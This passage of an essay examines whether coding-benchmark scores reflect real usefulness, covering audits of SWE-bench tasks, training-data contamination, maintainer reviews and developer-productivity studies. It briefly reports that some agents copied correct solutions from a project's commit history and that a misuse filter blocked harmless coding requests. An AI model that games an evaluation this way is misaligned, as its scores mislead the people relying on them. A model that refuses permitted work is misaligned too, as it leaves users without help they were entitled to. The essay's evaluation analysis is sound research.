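Other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, continuously collect new issues from GitHub, which are less likely to be in a model's training data. Collecting issues automatically is cheap, but checking them properly is expensive, as the repair of SWE-Bench Pro shows. Small additions to a benchmark also give imprecise scores. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. After agents saturated it, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) introduced a corrected version and a separate set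 of 19 tasks that extends to new fields. With 19 tasks, a score of 80% has a 95% interval of roughly 18 points either way.

Keeping tasks private, as with most of SWE-Bench Pro, also helps to keep them out of training data, but it prevents outsiders from checking them. OpenAI's audit and the repairs by Dan and colleagues both covered the public tasks. Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, contributed to 11 of the 28 changes in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The public has to trust the owner of a private benchmark to find such faults, and the owner may sell its own assistant.

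Owners could avoid some of this loss by keeping the tasks secret but publishing which numbered tasks each model solved. Liu and colleagues needed only this kind of record for their paired comparisons. This record wouldn't show whether the tests were fair, but owners could publish each task when they retire it, so that others could at least check afterwards.

Secrecy matters less when a company builds a private benchmark to choose an assistant for its own developers, because it doesn't have to convince anyone else. It can use tasks from its own code and test each model in the harness its developers will use. But the set will probably be small. Liu and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more, if the results are independent. They also expect private benchmarks to saturate for the same reason as public ones, so the company will have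 to keep adding harder tasks.

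## What does a benchmark score leave out?

A pass rate is good evidence of an assistant's usefulness only if the tests grade the code correctly, the model hasn't already seen the answers, and the tasks resemble the work people want done. A benchmark can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a benchmark could have flawless tests and secret problems, but the problems could be puzzles that no employer needs solved.

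### Do the tests grade the code correctly?

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). Three experts had approved every task when OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024, but they missed faults in at least 16% of the 500 tasks.

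An earlier paper, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), estimated a lower error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. OpenAI's reviewers looked at more tasks, so their figure is probably more accurate, although people can reasonably disagree about how vague a task must be to count as invalid.

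In July 2026, OpenAI published a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised this as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, five months after making it. The reviewers didn't examine the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so the true share could be higher.

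OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. One is overly strict tests, which reject working code because it differs from the original fix in some detail. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a user of the code checker pylint wanted its class diagrams to show the types written in the code. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem without using that name fails with an import error.

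Underspecified prompts leave out behaviour that the tests check. A sympy developer fixed three bugs in the function nthroot_mod in one pull request, but the SWE-bench Verified task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Incomplete code can pass tests with low coverage. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives an example from NodeBB, a program for running discussion sites. The task is to let people with an invitation register without an email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so code that still requires one can pass.

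Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary whose prompt specifies one space where the hidden test requires two. In the forum post's example, the tests themselves are wrong. They require an "is not one of" check to return false when given the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3.

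Three of these faults lower scores and low-coverage tests raise them, so nobody can correct a score by adding a fixed allowance for broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public tasks was 80.3%, but the engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound. Even if the best model solved all of those, it must also have passed at least 42% of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests explain part of this, since they were the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of all tasks. In about 5% of the benchmark, or 37 tasks, the model still passed tests that were unfair in some other way. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered them.

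The audits also took a lot of skilled work. For each task, an engineer had to read the description, the tests and the original fix, then decide whether a competent programmer could have worked out what the tests required. The two audits needed more than 2,200 of these reviews. AI agents helped with the second audit, but the engineers agreed with them about the kind of fault in only 74% of cases.

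Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its conclusions without saying which tasks were broken. Others therefore couldn't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks, and Dan and colleagues had to pay engineers to review the benchmark again.

### Has the model seen the answer?

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes, including roughly which version introduced it.

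OpenAI used GPT-5 to test how much of each SWE-bench Verified task three other models could reproduce. GPT-5.2-Chat reproduced the fix for one bug from a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and its fix when given only the task's ID. These examples are strong evidence that all three models were trained on some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised their scores.

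In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. In their example, the Django class QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite. The tasks stay the same, but a model can no longer rely on its memory of where things are or what they are called.

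Disguising the tasks lowered the pass rates of the four models tested by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Pass rates held up on disguised tasks that were newer than the models, although the models needed more steps to finish. This makes memory a much better explanation for the drop than the disguise making the code harder to understand. Most of the four models were small and cheap, so the effect on the best models could be different.

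The disguise removes some useful knowledge. A developer who works on Django benefits from an assistant that knows Django well, whatever the reason. Developers at a bank with millions of lines of private code don't get this benefit, and should probably expect performance closer to the disguised score.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated the effect without running new tasks. They first gave a model the beginnings of distinctive lines that recur in a project and checked whether it completed them exactly. If it did so often enough, the project was probably in its training data. They then counted the task as contaminated if the original bug fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended.

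When Wu and colleagues kept only tasks whose fixes developers had later changed or replaced, the top ten systems' pass rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% of their original value. The fall shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, which they take as a sign that newer models rely less on memory. However, long fixes are more likely to be changed than short ones, so the remaining tasks may also be harder, and some of the fall may be due to difficulty rather than contamination.

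A model can draw on memorised code without copying it exactly. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' passing solutions on its benchmark with the original code and found little resemblance. This is some evidence against word-for-word recall, but a model that remembers which file to change or what to call a parameter could still write the rest itself. The paper acknowledges that the comparison can't rule out memorisation.

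Some benchmark tasks contain their own solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding that in 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches, the solution already appeared in the bug report or its comments. Brand and Denain don't consider this a flaw, because many open-source projects ask people to suggest a fix when they report a bug. I think they're right if the goal is to measure how well a model handles such reports, but a developer whose customers write "the page is broken" will see worse results.

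Agents can also find the answer while they work. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's commit history, The Decoder reports. Keeping tasks out of training data wouldn't have prevented this. The testers would have had to delete the later commits from the agent's copy of the project.

### Does the task resemble the work?

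SWE-bench Verified is mostly a test of small bug fixes. According to Brand and Denain, 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, and the engineers who screened them thought about 90% would take an experienced developer less than an hour. Only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier.

The estimated times may be too short. When METR had engineers attempt four tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But the fixes in the under-15-minute group are small, with an average of five changed lines.

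The benchmark's gaps result largely from how people built it. They kept only pull requests that changed a project's tests, which favours small, self-contained bugs, and reviewers then removed tasks with unclear descriptions. Both steps made the grading fairer, but they also removed work that developers have to do, such as finding out what a vague request means.

SWE-Bench Pro faces the same conflict. To make strict tests fair, it adds a list of requirements to each task, with details such as the names that the tests expect. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows one of the resulting descriptions, which is 6,008 characters long and mentions about 39 names from the code. Few people write to a colleague in that much detail. According to the forum post, these lists also often specify details that the tests don't check.

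Snorkel AI gives agents short, natural requests instead. Agents may then build the same feature in different ways, so an AI agent follows experts' instructions to write tests that suit each solution. This seems a sensible way to make tasks more realistic, but someone then has to check that the AI-written tests are fair, which is a new form of the first problem.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

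Even a correct fix to a realistic bug may not be good enough to use. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 pull requests written by AI. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each pull request or ask for changes, and weren't told who or what had written it. The main analysis covers patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

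Reviewers don't always agree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions. To estimate how much this matters, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's merge rate by 0.68:

adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68

If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, and 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, the model's adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%.

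After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic tests' pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. With 47 human patches, the 95% interval for the 68% figure runs from about 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers' only mistakes are rejecting good patches. If they sometimes accept bad ones too, the adjusted rates are too high.

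The maintainers rejected some patches because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some because they broke other code, and some because they didn't fix the bug despite passing every test. Better tests could catch many patches in the last two groups. It is much harder to write a test for code that works but that nobody wants to maintain, and GPT-5 did noticeably worse than Anthropic's models in this respect.

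METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. Only one task had a patch that the tests rejected but a maintainer would accept. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, despite seeming to contradict it. OpenAI deliberately looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. METR's sample is also small, and one task in 27 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 20%.

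The study gave the models one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human contributor normally revises a pull request after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models couldn't write code that maintainers would accept. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the best. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The original fixes averaged only 17 changed lines, so the gap could be quite different for larger changes.

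The closest evidence for current models is FrontierCode 2.0, in which Cognition gives zero to any solution that fails one of the maintainers' essential criteria. Claude Opus 5.5's leading score of 45.5% suggests that code that maintainers would accept is still harder to write than code that passes tests. But the tasks are also much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the score doesn't show how much of METR's 24-point gap remains.

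### What is the score supposed to measure?

These problems all concern construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain with four parts: a phenomenon that people care about, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. For SWE-bench Verified, the phenomenon might be skill at software engineering, the task is fixing bugs in 12 Python projects, and the metric is the share of fixes that pass the tests. The claim could be that a model is ready to take over a team's bug reports.

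When a test is faulty, the grade doesn't reliably show whether the assistant completed the task. Contamination means the score partly measures memory instead of only the intended ability. A narrow set of tasks can't support a broad claim about the assistant, even if every grade is correct.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmarks weren't about programming. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. SWE-bench is better than average by this standard, since its tasks come from real projects.

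*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a similar scheme from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure vague concepts such as democracy. Researchers start with a broad background concept, narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument to measure that definition, and collect measurements. For a coding benchmark, the background concept might be "good at coding", and the definition "fixes a clearly described bug without breaking existing behaviour". The tests and harness are the instrument, and a 70% pass rate is a measurement.

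The scheme is useful because it separates arguments about the definition from arguments about the instrument. OpenAI's audits were about the instrument, since they checked whether the tests correctly identify a fixed bug. METR's study was mostly about the definition, since a maintainer can agree that a patch fixes the bug and still refuse to merge it. Repairing SWE-Bench Pro's tests addressed only problems with the instrument.

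Researchers can also check validity by comparing scores across benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two such checks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should be less similar to results from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a coding benchmark ranked models exactly as a mathematics benchmark did, it might be measuring mostly general ability rather than coding. Agreement between two coding benchmarks is weak evidence of validity if both take small bug fixes from well-known projects, because they could have the same faults.

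A further check is predictive validity, which here means whether models with higher scores help people get more done. That requires data from users.

Wallach and colleagues argue that current evaluations, which are flawed but "kind of work" and are used by everyone, are no longer good enough now that AI is in use in so many real settings. Their argument is convincing for someone deciding whether to let an agent change code without review, but a developer choosing which of two models to try first may need only a test that kind of works.

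### The case for keeping benchmarks

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, which is hard to arrange with people. Anyone can also check a benchmark if its tasks are public. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 random tasks, with help from Claude, and published the results the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion five months later. Outsiders could check few user studies this quickly and thoroughly, because the raw material is usually private.

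Private benchmarks lack this advantage. Ganhotra's example is OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE. The company reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 on it without describing the tasks or how it had vetted them. He proposes that every published score come with an audit trail, including the results of manual reviews, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. This would take little extra work where the reviews already exist. Publishing the labels from OpenAI's own audits would be an obvious first step.

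A flawed benchmark may still rank models usefully. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examines SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which agents build software in stages. In 25 of its 98 stages, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the agent had not been told and couldn't infer. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Yet removing the affected tests left the overall ranking much the same, presumably because they had lowered most agents' scores by a similar amount.

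Other faults do change the ranking. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a different benchmark in its index, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index.

The order can also depend on the definition of success. METR used its maintainer data to estimate each model's "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human an hour.

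| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first by either measure, but GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, because most of the tasks are short and the method has to extrapolate, so the exact order in the right-hand column doesn't mean much. The gap between the two columns is far larger than the noise. A manager who used the left-hand column to decide how large a job to hand over without review would choose jobs about six times too large for the best of these models.

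## Do higher benchmark scores mean that users get more done?

To find out whether benchmark scores predict usefulness, researchers must compare people who do similar work with different models. Most trials and studies of firms that adopt AI instead compare having an assistant with having none. Three studies compare models with each other. In two, researchers set the tasks, and people with better models tended to finish sooner. In the third, developers did their own work, and changing the model made no measurable difference.

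### An early comparison of seven models

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 people, about 80% of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and others had either a completion tool or a chat assistant. The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama, each in a completion and a chat version, plus GPT-4o for chat only. All seven are now far behind the best models.

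The 17 tasks included solving puzzles (mostly from HumanEval), changing existing code, and rearranging tables of data. Unlike a model in a benchmark, the assistant received only what the participant typed, so the result also depended on how well the participant explained the problem.

People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less (p = 0.04), those with the large CodeLlama 64 seconds less (p = 0.12), and those with GPT-4o 60 seconds less (p = 0.10). The small CodeLlama had the lowest benchmark scores, and people who used it took 10 seconds more than people without AI. The number of tasks completed didn't differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because participants finished only 3.6 on average.

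Mozannar and colleagues conclude that better benchmark scores help programmers, but not in proportion. They base this mainly on two comparisons between chat assistants. The large CodeLlama scored 19% higher than the small one on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster (95% interval from 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the large CodeLlama, but its users were only 8.3% faster (95% interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster).

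The intervals are too wide to show whether users' gains are proportional to benchmark gains. If the first gain was 2.8%, a proportional second gain would be about 4.5 times as large, or 12.5%, which is well inside the second interval. The GPT-4o group did no better than the GPT-3.5 group, which may mean that further benchmark gains stop helping. However, the researchers added the GPT-4o group months after the others, when the model came out, so its members weren't randomly assigned alongside the rest.

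The benefit also depended on the task. AI cut the time for data tasks by 26.3% and for changes to existing code by 17.1%, but people took 11.4% longer on the puzzles with AI. The researchers call this pattern only suggestive. If it holds up, it would be a problem for HumanEval's validity, since HumanEval contains only puzzles of this kind.

Users' preferences predicted time saved less well than benchmark scores did. People accepted 5% of the large CodeLlama's completions, compared with 9% of the small one's and 15% of GPT-3.5's. They also rated the large CodeLlama the least helpful, although they were faster with it than with the small one. Some complained that its suggestions ignored the code they had already written, and its chat replies took about 10 seconds instead of 5. Choosing between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would have meant picking the small one, which saved no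 time, although the gap between 5% and 9% could be chance (p = 0.19).

### Does each year of progress save time?

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested 13 chat models on office work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did a task from their own profession, either with one of the models or without AI. (In an earlier trial, Merali (2024), also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ten times as much computing power in training had made professional translators 12.3% faster.)

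None of the nine tasks involved writing software. The analysts, for example, judged whether a new checkout page led more of an online grocer's visitors to buy, and the consultants assessed Greece as a site for a textile factory. One group of managers chose a steel supplier for a construction project. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experts graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 fee.

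Each year of model progress was associated with an 8% reduction in task time. The published standard error implies a confidence interval of about 0.5% to 15%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Tasks that needed several steps with other software, such as making a project timeline in a spreadsheet, had a smaller reduction that wasn't statistically significant. The models could only chat, which probably limited their usefulness on those tasks.

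A bigger problem with treating the 8% as the benefit of a newer model is that the calculation includes the people without AI, as if they had used a model released in November 2022. If every model cut task time by the same 10%, these people would still be the slowest and would sit at the start of the timeline, so the fitted line would slope downwards even though newer models were no better than older ones.

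Merali also analyzes AI users alone, comparing the time they took with the computing power used to train each model. Ten times as much computing power was associated with about 6% less time, but the interval runs from 16% less to 6% more, so the result is compatible with both a useful gain from better models and no gain.

The trial's results on quality are more informative. For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had the experts grade answers that the models wrote alone, in effect a small static benchmark with human graders. The models' grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. But answers from people working with the models averaged about 4.3, whichever model they used. A rough test of the difference between the two trends gives a p-value of about 0.01.

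People with the strongest models therefore handed in worse work than the models produced alone, even though a better grade would have doubled their pay. Merali thinks people stop once the work seems good enough. They may also not have recognised how good the answer was, or have asked for help with only part of the task. Programmers may benefit more from a better model than consultants do, because they can run the code to see whether it works. Still, the trial shows that a model's score can rise a lot while the quality of its users' work stays the same.

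### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Hua took advantage of a government restriction to study developers working on their own projects. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Most of the Fable 5 users in the study switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

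Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua used these lines on GitHub to find 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days, and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 around the same time and had no pull requests naming Fable 5. The main outcome was the 7-day merge rate, the share of pull requests merged into the project within a week.

Different people use the two models for different projects, so comparing their overall merge rates would be misleading. In a sample from July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests naming Opus 4.8, the weaker model, and 89.2% of those naming Fable 5. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

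The suspension allows a better comparison, called difference-in-differences. Suppose that Fable 5 users merged 94% of their pull requests while they had the model and 91% during the suspension. Over the same dates, Opus 4.8 users went from 93% to 92%. The rate fell by 3 points among Fable 5 users and by 1 point among Opus 4.8 users, whose model hadn't changed, so the method attributes only the 2-point difference to the loss of Fable 5.

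Hua applied this idea to individual pull requests with the following model:

Y = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + ε

Y is 1 if developer i's pull request from day t was merged within a week, and 0 otherwise. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between developers, and γₜ for anything that affected everyone on the same day, such as a holiday. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests from before the release, from the first three days with the model, and from the two weeks after its return. Each β compares one of these periods with the suspension, and ε is the remaining variation. The estimated effect of having access to Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃.

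That average was +1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The method assumes that without the suspension, both groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel. Hua checked this with β₀, which compares two periods when nobody had Fable 5 and so should be close to zero. Its value of −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1) is compatible with zero, but it also suggests that the difference between the groups can shift by more than the estimated effect for reasons unrelated to Fable 5.

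### Five ordinary upgrades

Hua also compared the merge rates of 1,208 developers in the week before and the week after they moved to a new Claude model when it came out. The SWE-Bench Pro scores in the table are the ones Anthropic reported.

| Upgrade | Rise in benchmark score | Change in merge rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 points | −4.1 points (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 points | −0.1 points (−1.9 to +1.6) |
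| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 points | −0.8 points (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 points | −1.7 points (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 points | −3.5 points (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| All five combined | | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |

The combined estimate is much more precise than the one from the suspension, but these developers chose when to switch, which weakens the evidence. Some of the small decline also appeared among developers who didn't switch. Subtracting their change gives −1.1 points, with a wider interval of −3.1 to +0.9. A fault in Claude Code in the week after Opus 4.7's release may explain part of the largest drop.

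The benchmark gains may also be exaggerated, because all of these scores predate the repair of SWE-Bench Pro. A model that gets better at passing faulty tests scores higher without becoming more useful, which may partly explain why user results did not improve as much as the scores.

### How much could the merge rate have risen?

Before Fable 5 came out, the people who went on to use it were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only about 7 points. If Fable 5 had got a third of the remaining pull requests merged within a week, the rate would have risen by about 2.4 points, which is well inside the interval. A rise of 4.3 points, the interval's upper limit, would have required more than half of them to be merged in that time.

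This ceiling was even lower for the upgrades, because the developers who switched were already merging about 95% of their pull requests. The combined interval rules out the upgrades getting more than about 4% of the rest merged. But developers also abandon pull requests for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a change of plan, so a better model may not have been able to get many of them merged.

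In the suspension study, a merge mostly shows that the developer considered the work finished. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, the developer who opened the request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% of the requests had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. The merge rate would therefore hardly change if Fable 5 wrote cleaner code, of the kind that the maintainers in METR's review of test-passing patches wanted.

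The merge rate also does not measure how long the work took. If a developer would finish a change in 30 minutes with Fable 5 and in an hour with Opus 4.8, the change counts as merged in both cases.

### How much did developers use Fable 5?

Access to a model isn't the same as using it. In the first three days, 82.3% of the group's pull requests in the main analysis named Fable 5. The share was 0.9% during the suspension and 26.9% after the model returned, so on average it was about 54 points higher when Fable 5 was available. Dividing the effect of access by this gap, as Cui and colleagues did for Copilot, gives the effect for a pull request that actually used Fable 5:

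1.4 / 0.54 ≈ 2.7 percentage points

The interval for this estimate runs from −2.6 to +8.0. Since the merge rate could rise by only about 7 points, the suspension data can't rule out even the largest possible benefit from using Fable 5.

The model that returned in July was also different. Anthropic had added a stricter filter against misuse in cyberattacks, which blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. Until July 7, many subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returned model scored 54.8% on the company's coding benchmark, APEX-SWE, about 10 points lower than in June. Its lead over Opus 4.8 had roughly halved, from about 20 points to 9.5. The drop was almost entirely in debugging tasks.

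The estimate gives the period after the return as much weight as the first three days, so half of it reflects a weaker product that developers used for about a quarter of the pull requests in the analysis. The estimate for the first three days alone is even smaller, at +0.8 points for each pull request that used Fable 5 (interval −4.6 to +6.2), but three days gave developers little time to learn what the new model was good for.

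Another weakness is that few pull requests name a model. Hua looked for model names in the descriptions, but only about 1% of merged pull requests written with Claude Code name one there. The share of the Fable 5 users' pull requests that credited Claude also fell, from 16.5% in the first three days to 6.7% during the suspension. If these users moved their harder tasks to another company's agent when they lost Fable 5, the tasks they still did with Claude would be easier, and the loss would look less harmful than it was.

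Hua therefore repeated the analysis on all of the developers' pull requests, whether or not they named a model, and got +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). This avoids the problem of missing labels but dilutes any effect, because only 14% of these pull requests named Fable 5 in the first three days and 2% after its return, an average of 8%. Even if Fable 5 had raised the merge rate of those pull requests by the full 7 points, the overall rate would have risen by only about 0.6 points. Hua accepts that this check pulls the estimate towards zero and uses it only to see whether the effect is in the same direction.

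One version of this check, which gave equal weight to each developer instead of each pull request, produced an estimated benefit of 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1), which would be about half of the possible improvement. But this is the only statistically significant result among more than a dozen variations on the suspension analysis, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Outcomes with more room to improve

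Hua anticipated the objection about the ceiling and examined several outcomes with more room to change. The most useful is the number of pull requests developers merged each week, which has no fixed upper limit. After an upgrade, developers who switched merged 2.4% more than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

This is decent evidence against a dramatic jump in the first week, but it doesn't rule out a smaller, worthwhile one. In the field experiments by Cui and colleagues, going from no assistant to GitHub Copilot raised weekly pull requests by an estimated 26%, so a 10% increase from a single upgrade would be impressive. Even a 5% gain would matter to many teams, and this study couldn't reliably detect one.

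Hua couldn't make the same comparison for the suspension, because the way the control group was sampled made its activity fall over time. Hua therefore looked only at the Fable 5 users, who opened 4.8 pull requests per person per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua takes this as a sign that losing the model didn't slow them down.

Those figures leave out the first three days with Fable 5. In that period, the published counts work out to nearly ten pull requests per developer per day, about twice the usual rate. Developers got into the group by opening a pull request with Fable 5 on those days, so the study was bound to catch many of them when they were busy, which would raise the rate even if the model didn't help. All three days were also weekdays, and people may have been eager to try a new model. The rate didn't rise in the same way when Fable 5 came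 back, although by then developers were using it much less.

Developers merged about three quarters of their pull requests within an hour, so this share could rise by at most about 25 points. Access to Fable 5 changed it by 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8). However, the hour starts when the developer opens the pull request, after the model has done most of its work, so a faster merge mostly means that the developer clicked the merge button sooner.

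The automatic checks are a better answer to the ceiling problem. Many projects run tests on each pull request, and in the upgrade analysis 19% of the pull requests with checks failed at least one. This share changed by +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0), though it should have fallen if better models wrote more reliable code. An average upgrade therefore probably prevented at most a small fraction of the failures. However, developers can run tests before they open a pull request, and the checks would then not distinguish an agent that needed five attempts from one that needed one.

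Hua separately analysed developers who had at least one unmerged pull request in the week before an upgrade, since they had room to improve. Their merge rate changed by −1.3 points relative to similar developers who didn't switch, but the interval runs from −6.9 to +4.3.

These results make it unlikely that each upgrade brought a large, immediate increase in finished work. The paper's title, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, is a stronger claim. Supporting it would require a study that could rule out gains of a few per cent and measure whether developers finished the same work in less time.

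### Why do the studies disagree?

Hua suggests that the result was null mainly because developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. This fits the high merge rates and an Anthropic survey that Hua cites, in which more than half of 132 engineers and researchers said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. Developers would then be keeping for themselves the hard problems that raise a model's benchmark score.

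In the other two studies, the researchers chose the tasks. Mozannar and colleagues made sure that no model could solve all of their tasks, which left room for a better model to help. Their weakest model was also bad enough to waste people's time, whereas the weakest models in Hua's study were good enough for professionals to use every day.

The two trials also measured time, while Hua measured merges. A simple example shows why these can give different answers. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Asking the assistant and checking its code takes 10 minutes, and if the code is wrong, the developer throws it away and does the task by hand. If the assistant succeeds with probability p, the average time in minutes is:

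T = 10 + 60(1 − p)

| Assistant's success rate | Average time | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 minutes | All |
| 69% | 28.6 minutes | All |
| 80% | 22 minutes | All |
| 95% | 13 minutes | All |
| 97% | 11.8 minutes | All |

An assistant that succeeds 10% of the time makes the developer slower than working by hand, much as the small CodeLlama seemed to. Raising the success rate from 69% to 80%, roughly the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, cuts the time by 23%. But the developer finishes and merges every task in both cases, so the merge rate stays at 100%.

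Now suppose developers hand over only the tasks they expect to go well, and the better model raises the success rate on those from 95% to 97%. The time saving shrinks to 9%, although the benchmark gap is still 11 points. If developers spent all their time on such tasks, including the time they saved, they would merge about 10% more pull requests a week. That is just inside Hua's interval, and the real increase would be smaller because developers also attend meetings and do work they don't give to an agent.

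Better models could help more if developers began to hand over harder tasks. Hua found no sign of this in the week after an upgrade, when pull request descriptions were about as long as before and new features made up about the same share of the work. But people need time to learn what a new model can do, and a developer who has seen an agent fail at a kind of task may not give it that kind of task again for months.

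## Can records of everyday work replace an experiment?

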